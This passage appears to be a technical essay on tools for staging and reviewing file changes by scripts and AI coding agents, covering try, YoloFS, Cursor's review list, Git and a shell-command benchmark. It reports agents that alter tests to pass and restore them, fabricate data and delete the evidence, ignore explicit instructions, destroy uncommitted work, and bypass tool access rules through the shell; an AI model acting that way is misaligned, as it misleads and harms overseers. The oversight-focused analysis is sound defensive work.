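Running the command again is riskier because the second run may differ from the one that Ana reviewed. The documentation for binpash's *try* includes an example of staging the installer for the Rust programming language, using a command that downloads a script from the internet and immediately runs it. The staged result takes up 1.2 GB and includes changes to `.profile` and `.bashrc`, two settings files that the shell loads when it starts. If the user approved these changes and then ran the command again, the server could supply a newer installer that changes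 other files. Committing the staged result avoids this risk because it needs no second download.

A second run can also differ because the script uses the time or a random number, or because the user previews `./delete.sh` and then types `sh delete.sh`.

A dishonest program can exploit a second run too. It can easily tell that `try` is staging it, for instance because it appears to be running as the administrator, and it could behave well until the preview is over. If the tool then ran the command again, the bad behaviour would reach the real files, but `try` lets Ana commit the results of the run she previewed. This protection ends once she runs the program without `try`, as she presumably will if she has just installed it.

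### When the real files change before the commit

When Ana commits captured results, she is guaranteed to get the files she could have inspected, but they may no longer be consistent with the rest of her disk. Suppose she stages tidy.sh, goes to lunch without answering the question on the screen, and types `y` when she returns. The table shows what version 0.2.0 would do if one of the four files changed while she was away.

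| File | What happens during lunch | What the commit does |
|---|---|---|
| settings.txt, listed as modified | a colleague adds a line | replaces the whole file, so the colleague's line is gone |
| draft.txt, listed as deleted | a colleague writes another page | deletes the longer draft |
| sorted.txt, listed as added | another program creates a file with that name | overwrites that file |
| names.txt, not listed | a colleague adds a name | leaves names.txt alone, but sorted.txt lacks the new name |

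The code from PaSh compares the two layers again when it commits, but only to decide which operation to use, not to check whether a real file has changed since the preview. So it treats sorted.txt as modified, although the list Ana approved marked it as added, and overwrites it without a warning. The commit procedure in the 2026 paper lacks this check too. Its rule for deleted folders can also delete files that arrived after the preview, because it removes whatever folder is now at that path.

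For two of the four files, running the script again would have been better than committing, because it would have added Ana's line to the colleague's version of settings.txt and included the new name in sorted.txt. Either way, draft.txt and the other program's sorted.txt would have been lost. So committing is safer only if the files that the script used haven't changed. If they have, Ana should discard the results and stage the script again, but `try` gives her no sign that she needs to.

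A tool could detect most of these conflicts by recording the state of each file when the script first uses it and refusing to commit if that state has changed. `try` already collects some of this information, since a trace lists the files that a script read. hS, a system that runs a script's commands out of order to save time, uses `try` in this way. It holds back each command's changes and commits them only if no earlier command in the script altered a file that the later one had already read. Otherwise, it discards them.

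The danger is small when someone answers within seconds, but it grows when people keep staged results for later, which the documentation presents as normal use.

### Where a staged run differs from a normal one

The tests on the five scripts found no differences, but those scripts do nothing unusual with permissions, users or other programs. Lamprou and colleagues list several situations in which a staged run behaves differently from a normal one.

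The most important one involves the script's apparent administrator rights. Linux lets an administrator write to a file even if its permissions forbid it, and a script under `try` has this power over the user's own files. Suppose Ana has made budget.txt read-only to protect it, and a script tries to add a line. In a normal run, the script fails with an error. Under `try`, it succeeds, and `try` lists budget.txt as modified. To apply approved changes, version 0.2.0 uses a form of the copy command that removes a file it cannot open and puts the new one in its place. If Ana doesn't remember the protection and approves, `try` therefore overwrites a file that a normal run would have left unchanged.

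Some programs also change their behaviour when they appear to be running as root, the administrator's account. The researchers name npm as a possible example. In binpash's demonstration, an ordinary user stages `pip3`, which installs Python software, and gets a warning about running it as root.

The apparent rights do not extend to other users. A script that creates a user account, switches to another user or changes another user's file may fail in the staged run even if it would work normally. An add-on called try-gidmapper makes more of the user's groups available, but installing it requires administrator rights, and Lamprou and colleagues say its effects on security go beyond what `try` was meant to address.

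The script also can't stop other running programs. If it tries to stop Ana's web server before replacing the server's files, it won't find the server, because only the programs it started are visible to it. A commit applies only the file changes, so Ana would end up with new files while the server is still running.

OverlayFS can also make a script behave differently under `try`. Brown explains that, by default, it does not rename a folder from the lower layer and instead returns the error that programs get when they try to move a folder to another drive. `mv` handles this error by copying the folder and deleting the original. The result is the same, but renaming a folder of videos, which normally takes an instant, may take minutes and fill the disk. A program that doesn't handle the error would fail under `try` even though it normally works. If a drive is attached somewhere inside a folder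 such as `/home`, `try` needs extra software to build the overlay for the outer folder. When that software is missing, version 0.2.0 prints a warning and continues without an overlay for `/home`, and a script that needs the files there fails.

Selective commits can produce a state that no run of the script would have produced. Lamprou and colleagues give the example of a new file in a new folder. If the user accepts the file but refuses the folder, the file has nowhere to go, and `try` prints a warning. The staged files are still on disk, so the user can choose again.

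Combinations that cause no error are more worrying. `try` lists a file renamed from `a` to `b` as two changes, so a cautious user might accept the deletion of `a`, which looks like tidying up, and refuse the unfamiliar `b`. Each choice is valid on its own, so neither triggers a warning, but with `a` deleted, `b` is the only copy of the data. The user can still recover it from the upper layer until someone removes that layer.

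A commit can also end up partial by accident. Version 0.2.0 applies the changes one at a time. If one fails, it prints a warning and continues with the rest, without undoing the changes already made.

### Programs written to get around it

Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to guard against mistakes and accidents, and they say it does not cover programs written to bypass it. The project's introduction, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, warns users not to use it to run commands they don't already trust, because network calls still go through. A hostile script could send Ana's passwords to a stranger before she sees the change list.

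`try` still catches harmful code that wasn't written with it in mind. One of the paper's examples is node-ipc, a JavaScript library whose earlier versions tampered with system files. When a developer runs the library's tests under `try`, the list of changes shows `/etc/passwd`, the file that records the machine's user accounts, as modified.

Users can reduce the risk from scripts that read too much by cutting off their network access or by hiding chosen files. To hide a file, the user puts a deletion marker for it in the layer above the real files before the script starts. In tests on five open-source projects, a script that Git runs automatically before it saves a change tried to copy `/etc/passwd` into the project's README. With that file hidden, the copy failed, the rest of the work came out as usual, and the slowdown was at most 1.3 times. However, hiding protects only the files the user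 names, and a user who could predict which files a script would target would have less need for a staged run.

### A live preview while writing

`try` shows its list once, after the script has finished. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) uses the same kind of layers to show a script's effects while the user is still writing it. The user works in an ordinary text editor, and a browser window next to it displays a copy of the script. Each time the user saves, ShellVis reruns the whole script from the same starting state and shows, beside each command, what the command printed and which files it added, removed or modified. For a loop, the user moves a slider to choose which repetition to view.

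In one example, a user writes a script that sorts photos into folders by year. The command `mv $f $year` should move a photo into the folder `2022`, but that folder doesn't exist yet, so `mv` renames the photo to `2022`. The next photo from that year then overwrites it. The user sees the overwrite next to the line that caused it, adds a command that creates the folder, and saves the script again. The original photos are intact.

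ShellVis doesn't commit its results, so the user must run the finished script again in a terminal, with the risks that a second run brings. The prototype is also less secure than `try`. It runs on macOS, which has no namespaces, and the researchers couldn't reliably make macOS treat the merged view as the root folder. Relative paths lead into the merged view, but full paths lead to the real files. If delete.sh ran in this prototype and its folder name were empty, `rm` would receive `/*` and start deleting the real files. Horowitz and Heer rule out general use of the prototype for this reason.

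ShellVis stacks two writable layers on top of the real files so that it can match each change to the command that made it. Each command writes to the top layer. When the command finishes, ShellVis lists the changes, moves them into the second layer, and empties the top layer. The next command then runs on files that include all earlier changes, but the top layer contains only its own. If two commands write at the same time, both sets of changes go into the top layer, and ShellVis may attribute them to the wrong command.

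## Recording changes command by command

If an agent's whole session runs under `try`, the change list at the end might include settings.txt but can't show which of the agent's 300 commands changed it. If two commands did, the upper layer contains only the final version, so the user can't keep the first change and undo the second.

YoloFS keeps a separate record for each command. Zhong and colleagues built it after studying the 290 reports and presented it in 2026 at SOSP, an operating systems conference. It consists of a file system that runs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and a command-line tool called `yolo`. As with `try`, the agent works on a merged view of the whole disk while the real files stay as they were, but YoloFS stores the changes differently.

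### Contents, paths and journal

OverlayFS puts a changed file in the upper layer at the same path it has on the real disk. YoloFS separates the contents of files from their paths, and uses three structures to do so:

- The flat file store is a folder with the contents of every file the agent has created or changed. The files in it have numbers instead of names.
- The override tree maps each changed path to its current contents. A path can lead to a numbered file in the store, to a file or folder on the real disk, or to nothing, which means that the agent deleted or moved what was there.
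- The session journal lists every change to the tree in order. The kernel only adds to the end of it.

The tree is in memory, where the kernel uses it to find files for the agent. The store and the journal are on disk, so the tool can rebuild the tree from the journal after a crash.

This separation lets YoloFS rename a file without copying it. If an agent renames a 1 GB video, YoloFS makes the new path lead to the old file on the real disk and the old path lead to nothing. OverlayFS would copy the whole video to the upper layer and leave a deletion marker at the old name. YoloFS does copy a whole file when a program opens it for writing, unless the program empties the file first.

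### Six system calls

A system call is a request that a program makes to the kernel, such as to open or delete a file. Zhong and colleagues give an example with six system calls, in which the real disk has a folder `a` containing the files x, y and z.

| Step | System call | What changes in the tree | Journal record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `open(a/x, O_TRUNC)` empties x | `a/x` leads to file 1 in the store | `S a/x 1 a/x` |
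| 2 | `write()` puts new text in x | nothing | none |
| 3 | `unlink(a/y)` deletes y | `a/y` leads to nothing | `D a/y a/y` |
| 4 | `rename(a/x, a/y)` renames x to y | `a/y` leads to file 1, `a/x` to nothing | `R a/x a/y 1 ∅` |
| 5 | `mkdir(c/)` creates a folder | `c/` leads to folder 2 in the store | `S c/ 2 ∅` |
| 6 | `rename(a/, c/b/)` moves the first folder into the new one | `c/b/` leads to the real `a/`, and `a/` to nothing | `R a/ c/b/ a/ ∅` |

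The letters stand for stage, delete and rename, and ∅ stands for "nothing". Each record ends with what the path led to before the change (a rename has two such fields, one for each path). Before step 1, for example, `a/x` led to the real `a/x`, and afterward it leads to file 1. Step 2 leaves no record because it changes only the text inside file 1, and the path still leads there.

The user sees the net change, the difference between the files before and after the session. The tool calculates it by replaying the journal, rebuilding the tree and comparing each path with the real disk.

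| Path after step 6 | Leads to | On the real disk | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c/` | folder 2 in the store | doesn't exist | added |
| `c/b/` | the real folder `a/` | exists as `a/` | renamed from `a/` |
| `c/b/x` | nothing | exists as `a/x` | deleted |
| `c/b/y` | file 1 in the store | exists as `a/y` | modified |
| `c/b/z` | no entry of its own | exists as `a/z` | none (it moved with its folder) |

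The agent deleted y and put a rewritten x in its place. The result correctly lists y as "modified", but a reader would probably conclude that the agent had edited y.

If the user commits, the tool moves the real folder to its new path, installs file 1 as y and deletes x. The order of such steps can matter. When an agent has swapped the names of two files, moving either one first would overwrite the other, so the tool first moves them to temporary names.

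### One command's changes

By default, the tool takes a snapshot after every command. Each snapshot adds a marker to the journal. The records between two markers form a segment, which normally holds the changes from one command.

A marker alone would not preserve a file's earlier contents, because the next command could overwrite file 1 in the store. YoloFS therefore counts the markers and labels each stored file with the count when that file was created. This label is called the file's generation. When a program opens a file from an older generation for writing, YoloFS creates a new numbered file and keeps the old one. This can take a lot of disk space. If 100 commands each add a line to a 1 GB log, the store ends up with about 100 GB of logs. The paper's performance tests measure time, not disk space.

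The tool can work out what a command changed from that command's segment of the journal alone, because the records include fields for the previous state. The first record in the segment that mentions a path shows what the path led to when the segment began, and replaying the segment shows what it leads to at the end. Without those fields, the tool would have to rebuild the tree as it was before the command and compare it with the tree afterwards. That would require replaying the journal from the beginning, which takes longer as the session goes on.

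Suppose that the first three calls in the example came from one command and the last three from another. The second segment would be:

```
R a/x a/y 1 ∅
S c/ 2 ∅
R a/ c/b/ a/ ∅
```

These lines are enough to work out that the second command created a folder, renamed x to y and moved the folder containing them. File 1 is the same file at the start and end, so the command changed no contents. The first segment shows that the earlier command modified x and deleted y. The entry "y modified" appears only when the tool combines the two.

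The records do not show which program made each change. If the agent's first command starts a web server that keeps running, and the server creates a file during the fifth command, that file will appear among the fifth command's changes. ShellVis has a similar problem with commands that write at the same time.

### Going back without erasing the history

After each command, the agent sees the list of changes and can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. The researchers call this travel. The tool replays the segments that led to the snapshot and gives the rebuilt tree to the kernel. The kernel then adds a marker with the destination to the journal, where the abandoned segments remain without affecting the current files.

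Zhong and colleagues show how this works with an agent that changes its mind twice.

| Segment | What the agent does | Part of the final state? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | makes some changes and takes snapshot 1 | yes |
| 1 | makes more changes, decides they were a mistake, and returns to snapshot 1 | yes |
| 2 | decides that going back was the mistake, and returns to the end of segment 1 | no |
| 3 | continues from there and takes a final snapshot | yes |

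The tool works backwards from the last segment to find which ones to replay. Segment 3 began with a return to the end of segment 1, so the tool skips segment 2 and goes on to segments 1 and 0. It then replays segments 0, 1 and 3 in order.

Travel undoes only what the agent did. If Ana edits a real file that the agent has not touched, her edit remains after the agent goes back, because the path still leads to the real file. She would want this, but it means the agent may not return to exactly the files it saw before.

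### Why only the user can commit

If an agent could commit its own changes, it could make a mistake permanent before anyone reviewed it. An instruction not to commit would be weak protection, because the model ignored an explicit instruction in 38 of the 290 reports.

YoloFS enforces the rule in the kernel. As in `try`, every agent command runs with the merged view as its root folder. When a program tries to commit, the kernel checks its root folder and rejects the request if that folder is the merged view, since the request then came from the agent's side. Ana's terminal has the real root folder, so `yolo commit` works there. The agent can't abort the session either, which would discard all the staged changes. Ana can also leave the changes staged and decide later.

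As with `try`, though, waiting is risky because a commit can overwrite edits that other people made in the meantime. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between concurrent sessions to other tools.

### Git, snapshotting file systems and OverlayFS

Other tools can also save a series of states, but they differ in what each state covers and what it costs.

| Tool | What one saved state covers | Main cost |
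|---|---|---|
| Git | the tracked files in one project | scans the project's folders, then hashes and stores each changed file |
| ZFS and Btrfs | a folder tree chosen in advance, or a whole file system, with changes from every program | the files must already be on a disk in that format |
| OverlayFS | everything that changed since the last layer began | a new layer for each state, and slower lookups as layers pile up |
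| YoloFS | one command's changes anywhere on the disk | a journal marker, plus a new copy when a later command writes to the same file |

A harness could record changes command by command by making a Git commit after each one, but only for the files that Git tracks. The agent could also damage this history, since Git keeps it in an ordinary folder inside the project. Under YoloFS, that damage would be a staged change that the user could discard.

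The file systems ZFS and Btrfs have built-in snapshots, but these don't separate the agent's changes from the user's, so restoring one could discard an hour of Ana's own work. YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, a page on the project's website, also describes these systems as supporting only "destructive rollback", which erases everything after the restored snapshot. That seems too strong, because both systems support clones, which are writable copies of a snapshot, as Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Fork, Explore, Commit*. A user could presumably open an earlier state as a clone and keep the later one.

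With OverlayFS, someone could freeze the upper layer after each command and add a new one on top. The kernel would then have to search every layer to find an unchanged file. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect by overwriting the same ten files before each snapshot. They then timed 100 file creations or 100 reads, according to YoloFS's *yolo-bench*, which documents the tests. Both became slower on OverlayFS as the snapshots accumulated. At about 50 snapshots, OverlayFS failed because the list of layers was too long for the kernel to accept. An agent can run that many commands early in a session.

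YoloFS did not slow down in this test, because the kernel uses only the current tree, however many snapshots there are. Its commits, however, take longer as the number of snapshots grows. The test overwrote only ten files per snapshot, which is a light load, so it is better evidence about the number of snapshots than about their size.

YoloFS renamed already staged files faster than Ext4, the ordinary Linux file system underneath it, because it only has to change the tree in memory and add a line to the journal. OverlayFS has an option that avoids copying when a program renames a folder, but it is off by default and doesn't help with single files. In tests of reading and writing a staged 1 GB file, YoloFS stayed within 2% of Ext4's speed, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower.

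The most realistic test replays a programmer's work on a real series of Linux kernel patches. A script sets up a working copy and builds the kernel. For each patch, it then searches and reads files, edits them, rebuilds the kernel and makes a Git commit. At the end, it commits all the changes to the real disk. YoloFS took as long as Ext4, except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS, partly because it had to set up the merged view again for every snapshot.

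The script took a snapshot after each editing command, not after every command as YoloFS does by default. More snapshots would probably have widened the gap, since each one adds more overhead on OverlayFS. However, OverlayFS was not designed for this job, and the researchers had to add their own steps to imitate YoloFS's features. They did not time Git, ZFS or Btrfs, so they inferred those tools' overhead from how the tools work.

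### BranchFS and AgentFS

Wang and Zheng built BranchFS for agents that try several solutions at once. Each attempt gets its own branch, with its own view of the files. When the first branch commits, BranchFS invalidates the others because they started from files that have now changed. While branches exist, it also blocks writes to the state they came from, which prevents some conflicts that can arise before a commit. A branch can have branches of its own, so a harness could create one for each command.

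BranchFS creates a branch in less than 350 microseconds regardless of how many files there are, and users don't need administrator rights. But it looks for a file in the current branch, then in its parent, and so on back to the real files, so a long chain of branches is slow for the same reason as a stack of layers. In the kernel test, BranchFS added more than two minutes to a build that normally takes 20 seconds, and YoloFS's *Performance evaluation* reports that a bug then stopped it from continuing.

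AgentFS, from the database company Turso, keeps the agent's changes in a single database file. It copies a whole file on the first write and marks deletions, much as OverlayFS does. It also records file operations. The command `agentfs diff` shows the changes, and `agentfs timeline` shows the agent's actions in order. Zhong and colleagues say that AgentFS does not expose the effects of individual commands. A user could perhaps work out some of them from the timeline, but reading a list for each command would be easier. AgentFS takes a snapshot by copying the database file, which takes more time and space as the file grows.

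### What the net change hides

Suppose Ana asks an agent to fill in the missing email addresses in members.csv, her club's membership list. The agent can't find the addresses, so it writes a program that makes them up from the members' names. It runs the program and then deletes it.

| Command | Journal segment | Change list for the command |
|---|---|---|
| creates guess.py | `S guess.py 1 ∅` | guess.py added |
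| runs `python3 guess.py` | `S members.csv 2 members.csv` | members.csv modified |
| runs `rm guess.py` | `D guess.py 1` | guess.py deleted |

The net change for the session is one line, "members.csv modified". It omits guess.py, which didn't exist at the start or the end. Ana expected members.csv to change, and the new addresses look plausible, so the net change gives her no reason to object. The journal shows her that a program appeared just before the addresses did. She can also read the program, because deleting guess.py only changed the tree and left file 1 in the store.

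The change list for a single command also shows only the net change, though over a shorter time. If the agent had created, run and deleted guess.py in one line of commands joined by `&&`, the list for that line would have contained only members.csv, but the journal would still have all three records.

Even the journal is incomplete. Ordinary reads leave no record, and neither do writes to a file that the same command has already staged, as in step 2 of the earlier example. If a command switches a setting off, does something and switches it back on, the store keeps only the final version of the settings file.

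The net change is usually a better place to start than the history when deciding whether to commit. The history is much longer and consists mostly of routine steps. In the kernel test, the journal must have had more than 100,000 records, and few people would learn anything from reading them. A temporary file that a compiler created and removed doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what will be on the disk afterwards.

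The history matters when the reviewer can't judge a result by looking at it, as with test results or the made-up email addresses. Some of the 290 reports describe agents that changed a test to make it pass instead of fixing the program. If an agent did this and then restored the test, its message that all the tests had passed would be misleading, but the final files would show no sign of the change. With a snapshot after each command, the altered test would still be in the store.

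A reviewer also needs the history to undo one bad command out of many, or to see what an agent tried before it returned to an earlier snapshot. The reviewer has to check the history before aborting the session, because `yolo abort` clears the journal and the store along with the changes.

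## Changes that a report can leave out

If a file isn't on a change list, either nothing changed it or the tool didn't check it. A reviewer can't tell which from the list alone. They also need to know which files the tool watches and which properties of each file it compares, and the common tools differ a lot on both.

### Scripts and an editor's review list

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lists the files that the agent changed so that the user can review them. In 2026, a user reported on Cursor's forum that the list left out files changed by Python scripts, which the agent sometimes wrote to make similar edits in many files at once. A reply in the thread, *Code changed generated by python script is not included in summary file*, calls this "a known limitation". The list covers only changes that the agent makes with its built-in edit tools, not those it makes in the terminal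 with a script or a standard command such as `sed`.

The list can therefore be short even when the agent has changed many files. Suppose the agent runs a script to correct a misspelled name in 200 files, then uses its edit tool to fix one file that the script missed. The list will contain only that last file.

The reply suggests telling the agent to edit files directly, and adds that this usually helps but isn't guaranteed.

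The gap comes from how harnesses run tools. A harness carries out built-in edits itself, so it can record which files changed. When the agent runs a shell command, the harness passes it on and receives only the printed output. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, and all six give the agent both kinds of tool. Any of them would share Cursor's gap if it built its review list from built-in edits alone, but having a shell tool doesn't prove that a harness does this. The split between built-in and shell tools also weakens access rules. In 77 of the 290 reports, a rule on the built-in tools did not extend to the shell, so an agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool could still print it with `cat`.

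Some researchers favour agents that have only a shell. For such an agent, a list like Cursor's would always be empty.

### What Git compares

Git would catch all 200 corrected files, because it compares the files themselves, regardless of how the agent changed them. But it covers only one project, and programmers can tell it to skip files by listing them in a file called `.gitignore`. Zhong and colleagues point out that these files are often sensitive or large. A typical example is `.env`, where many projects keep passwords and access keys. If an agent overwrites an ignored `.env`, Git reports no change and has no earlier version to restore.

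Git also compares the files with the last commit, which may be much older than the agent's session. Suppose Ana spends a morning editing settings.txt without committing, and the agent then runs `git reset --hard`, which returns every tracked file to its last committed state. Her edits are lost, but `git status` reports no changes because settings.txt matches the last commit again. A tool that compared the file with its state at the start of the session would list it as modified. According to YoloFS, agents "routinely destroy uncommitted work" with commands like this one, although the page gives no figures.

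If the agent commits its own changes, `git status` also looks clean, so Ana has to compare the project with an older commit to find out what the agent did.

For an ordinary file, Git records only one permission, whether the file is executable (can be run as a program). It doesn't record the owner, the timestamps, the extended attributes or who can read the file, and it doesn't track empty folders. So `git status` can be clean even if a script has changed who can read a file.

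### Which changes appear in which list

The table compares Cursor's list and Git with two methods from `try`. The overlay column gives the labels that version 0.2.0's code would print. The last column describes the system-call trace that `try` records by default. A question mark means the answer is not established.

| Change | Cursor's review list | Git | Overlay comparison | System-call trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
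| Contents | only with the edit tools | yes | "modified" | shows that a program opened the file for writing |
| New file | only with the edit tools | yes, but not an empty folder | "added" | yes |
| Deletion | ? | yes | "deleted" | yes |
| Rename | no | a guess from similar contents | one deletion and one addition | yes |
| Executable permission | no | yes | "modified" | if the request names the path |
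| Other permissions | no | no | "modified" | if the request names the path |
| Owner | no | no | the change fails in the staged run | probably, if the request names the path |
| Timestamps | no | no | "modified" | probably, if the request names the path |
| Extended attributes | no | no | probably "modified" | probably, if the request names the path |
| Target of a link | no | yes | "symlink", without the target | yes |
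| Files that Git ignores | ? | no | same as other files | same as other files |
| Files outside the project | ? | no | same as other files | same as other files |

Most of the "no" entries for Cursor follow from the tools it provides. According to Zhong and colleagues, its built-in file tools can read, edit, delete and search. The agent has to use the terminal to rename a file or change its permissions, and Cursor's list leaves out what happens there. It is unclear from the forum reply whether the list includes deletions made with the built-in tool.

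The overlay comparison covers the most files, but it labels several kinds of change "modified". ChatGPT's crawl script, which resets 10,000 timestamps, would produce 10,000 lines ending in "(modified)". A script that replaced the contents of those files with zeros would produce the same list.

The entry for the owner is different because commands that involve other users or groups fail in a staged run, as PaSh warns. On Linux, ordinary users can't give their files to someone else, but they can assign a file to another group that they belong to. A script that changes a file's group this way works in a real run but fails under `try`, so the change list omits the group change.

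Version 0.2.0 can also miss deletions, going by its code. Take a script with these two lines:

```
rm -r photos
mkdir photos
```

The script deletes a folder of photos and creates an empty one with the same name. OverlayFS marks the new folder as opaque instead of keeping a deletion marker for each photo. The code from PaSh doesn't check for that mark, and it skips folders that exist in both layers, so it finds nothing to report. If the script did nothing else, `try` wouldn't list any changes or ask Ana whether to commit them.

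Her photos are safe at that point, because a commit relies on the same comparison. The danger is that she takes the folder's absence from the report as proof that the script is harmless and runs it without `try`. The commit procedure that Lamprou and colleagues described in 2026 does check for the mark, so the newer version presumably lists the folder too.

### A private key that everyone can read

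Suppose Ana's project includes site.key, the private key that her club's website uses to prove its identity. Only Ana can read it. The web server reports that it can't open the file, Ana asks an agent to fix the error, and the agent writes a script that contains this line:

```
chmod 644 site.key
```

The three digits set the permissions for the owner, the owner's group and everyone else. A 6 allows reading and writing, a 4 allows only reading, and a 0 allows neither. The key's permissions were 600 and are now 644, so anyone with an account on the machine can copy it. Ana wanted the web server to read the key, but she didn't ask to give everyone else access.

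The change doesn't appear in Cursor's list because the script ran in the terminal. Git doesn't show it either, because the only file permission Git tracks is whether a file is executable, and the key wasn't executable before or after the change. Git also wouldn't show the change if the project ignored site.key, as it probably should, or if the key were in another folder.

With `try`, the new permissions go to a copy of the key in the upper layer, and version 0.2.0 prints:

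```
/home/ana/club/site.key (modified)
```

This line is enough to make a careful reader suspicious, but Ana will probably think, wrongly, that the script replaced the key. If she compares the contents of the two copies, she'll find no difference and may decide that the entry is a false alarm, especially if she knows that `try` also lists files that a program opened for writing but didn't change. To find the real problem, she would have to compare the copies' permissions. If she commits, the code from PaSh copies the file along with its permissions, and everyone can read the real key.

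`try` could easily avoid this confusion, because both copies are on the disk when it makes the list. It could compare their permissions as well as their contents and print something like "permissions changed from 600 to 644, contents unchanged".

Users of `try` did catch the unwanted `chmod +x *`, but Lamprou and colleagues give this as an example of a change list longer than the user expected. A user can notice the extra length without knowing what "modified" means, but a single key among files that Ana expected the script to modify would be much harder to spot.

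It is unclear how YoloFS displays this case. Zhong and colleagues explain how it stages new files, edits, deletions and renames, but not permission changes. The review labels files as added, modified, deleted or renamed, and only "modified" could fit. In their sample output, the new line appears below the name of the modified file. The sample on the project's website, from an earlier version, instead gives a count of added and removed lines, such as `+5 −0`. Neither format would show what happened to site.key, because none of its lines changed. The tests in which agents looked for hidden side effects don't settle the question either, since the harmful commands deleted, overwrote or copied files.

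A system-call trace can come closer to showing the change. Lamprou and colleagues count `chmod` as a write, so site.key would appear in the trace from `try`. But their sample trace marks each path only with `r` for reading or `w` for writing, so Ana would learn no more from it than from "modified". `strace`, the program that `try` uses for tracing, can record the details of each system call. It would show the new permissions, 644, but not the old ones.

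The default trace can also miss the change, because it covers only requests that name a path. A program can open a file and then change its permissions through the open file without naming it again. If the script opened site.key only for reading, the trace would list it as a file the script had read. Users can add such requests to the trace, but they would have to know in advance to do so.

### How a benchmark missed the same changes

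Researchers who test language models on shell commands have run into the same gaps. InterCode, a benchmark from 2023, gives a model a task in plain English, runs the model's command in a container, and compares the result with that of a reference command. It uses Git in a few test folders to find out which files a command changed.

*Local LLMs for NL2Bash* (Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens, presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026) explains why tracking the test folders with Git wasn't enough. Git missed changes outside those folders, as well as changes to owners, groups and permissions. For example, the command `ls;rm -rf /etc` lists the files in the current folder and then deletes the system's settings. If the task was to list the files, this command got a perfect score, because Git didn't track `/etc`.

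The researchers checked the 300 tasks in InterCode-ALFA, a later version that also used Git, and found 18 (6%) whose scores were invalid because the benchmark didn't detect every change. Some tasks, for instance, involved the user's home folder, which the benchmark didn't monitor. The researchers counted only tasks whose scores were affected, not how often models made unrequested changes that the benchmark missed.

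Jacobs and colleagues also found gaps in the methods of two other groups. One group used the change list built into Podman, a container system similar to Docker, but that list omits some file changes. The other wrote a separate checking script for each task. Such a script can confirm that the command did its job, but it catches a side effect only if its author thought to check for it.

### Using `rsync` to find changes

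Jacobs and colleagues replaced Git with the copying program `rsync`, which has to work out which files differ before it can copy them. With a dry run, it stops there and prints the differences, so it can serve as a change detector. The researchers compare the files after each command with a reference copy, using five options:

| Option | What it does here |
|---|---|
| `archive` | includes permissions, owners, groups, timestamps and symbolic links in the comparison |
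| `omit-dir-times` | ignores the timestamps of folders |
| `dry-run` | copies nothing |
| `itemize-changes` | prints a code for each file that shows which properties differ |
| `compare-dest` | names the reference copy |

This would handle site.key well, because a file's code has separate positions for its contents and permissions. The method also detects new or deleted empty folders. It covers the whole system except `/proc`, `/sys`, `/dev`, `/run` and `/tmp`, which hold temporary files or data that the system generates as it runs.

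The researchers say their setup doesn't track hard links, extended attributes, or access control lists. Hard links are additional names for the same file, and `rsync` reports them as new files. Access control lists give individual users or groups access to a file beyond its ordinary permissions. A script could use one to let another user read `site.key`, and the comparison wouldn't show who had gained access. `rsync` can track all three, but the researchers left them out because no task in the benchmark needed them.

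They don't mention a further gap. To save time, `rsync` normally assumes that a file's contents are the same if its size and modification time are the same, and the five options don't change this. If a script replaced "yes" with "non" in a settings file and then restored the old timestamp, the file would count as unchanged. Scripts rarely do this unless they are written to hide changes, and another `rsync` option compares checksums instead, though this means reading every file.

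### Detecting a change and acting on it

The new benchmark divides its tasks into three types, according to whether they call for printed output, file changes or both. For a task that calls only for file changes, the score is

S = 1 − erf(|C<sub>m</sub> Δ C<sub>g</sub>|)

where C<sub>m</sub> is the set of changes that the model's command made and C<sub>g</sub> is the set that the reference command made. The symbol Δ stands for the changes that are in one set but not in the other, and the vertical bars count them. The error function, erf, turns the count into a number between 0 and 1. With no differences the score is 1, and a single extra or missing change lowers it to about 0.16. Only a score of 1 counts as success, so any unrequested change that `rsync` detects makes the attempt fail.

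For a task that calls only for output, the score depends on how closely the output resembles that of the reference command, and file changes don't count. Under this formula, `ls;rm -rf /etc` would still get full marks for listing the files, even though `rsync` now detects that `/etc` is gone. The old scoring gave file changes two-thirds of the weight on every task, so with the new monitoring it would have penalised this command.

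Jacobs and colleagues had a good reason to drop the old weights, which gave at least two-thirds of the marks to any command that changed no files, even if its output was wrong. But the new formula fixes that by ignoring file changes in the tasks where every file change is unrequested. Where file changes do count, a command loses as many marks for leaving a stray file behind as for deleting an important one. The researchers say that their scoring doesn't account for the impact of unexpected changes, and they suggest adding a penalty for changes to critical folders such as `/etc`.

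The study tested 22 freely available models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, using ten prompt wordings. A model solved a task if at least two of three attempts succeeded. Qwen3-14B had the best result, 82%, and the average with the simplest prompt was 60%. These figures measure how often the models completed the tasks, but not how often they did so without making other changes, since a model may have solved an output task while also making file changes that the score ignored.

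The researchers also tested the scoring on commands they knew to be right or wrong. They wrote realistic mistakes, such as deleting all the files in a folder instead of only the text files. The new formula and a better method of comparing output raised the F1 score from 73.5 to 79.8 out of 100. The evidence for the new change detection comes from the 18 tasks that Git-based tracking had scored incorrectly, not from this improvement, because both versions in this test used `rsync`.

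## Condensing the change list into a summary

A change list can be complete and still be too long to read. Suppose Ana has 10,000 photos in `/home/ana/photos/originals` and asks an AI model for a script that puts a smaller copy of each one in the empty folder `/home/ana/photos/small`. The script makes the copies, but it also adds a line to the shell start-up file `.bashrc`, lets everyone read `people.csv` (a private list of who is in the photos), and deletes one of the originals.

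If a tool stages the run and records permission changes separately, which not every tool does, its list has 10,003 entries:

```
/home/ana/.bashrc                      modified
/home/ana/photos/originals/00417.jpg   deleted
/home/ana/photos/people.csv            permissions 600 → 644
/home/ana/photos/small/00001.jpg       added
... 9,999 more photos added
```

At one line per second, Ana would need 2 hours and 47 minutes to read the list. The three changes that matter are at the top here, but they could be anywhere. Version 0.2.0 of `try`, for example, prints changes in the order the `find` command encounters them.

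The quickest way to shorten a list is to show only the beginning. In the Rust example from *Do, or do not. There is no try*, the user passes the list to `head`, a command that prints only the first ten lines. The start-up file `.profile` happens to come first in that list, so the user sees it. In Ana's case, all ten lines could be about photos, and `head` doesn't show how many lines it left out.

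### A test for a faithful summary

A summary is faithful to the change list if it meets three conditions:

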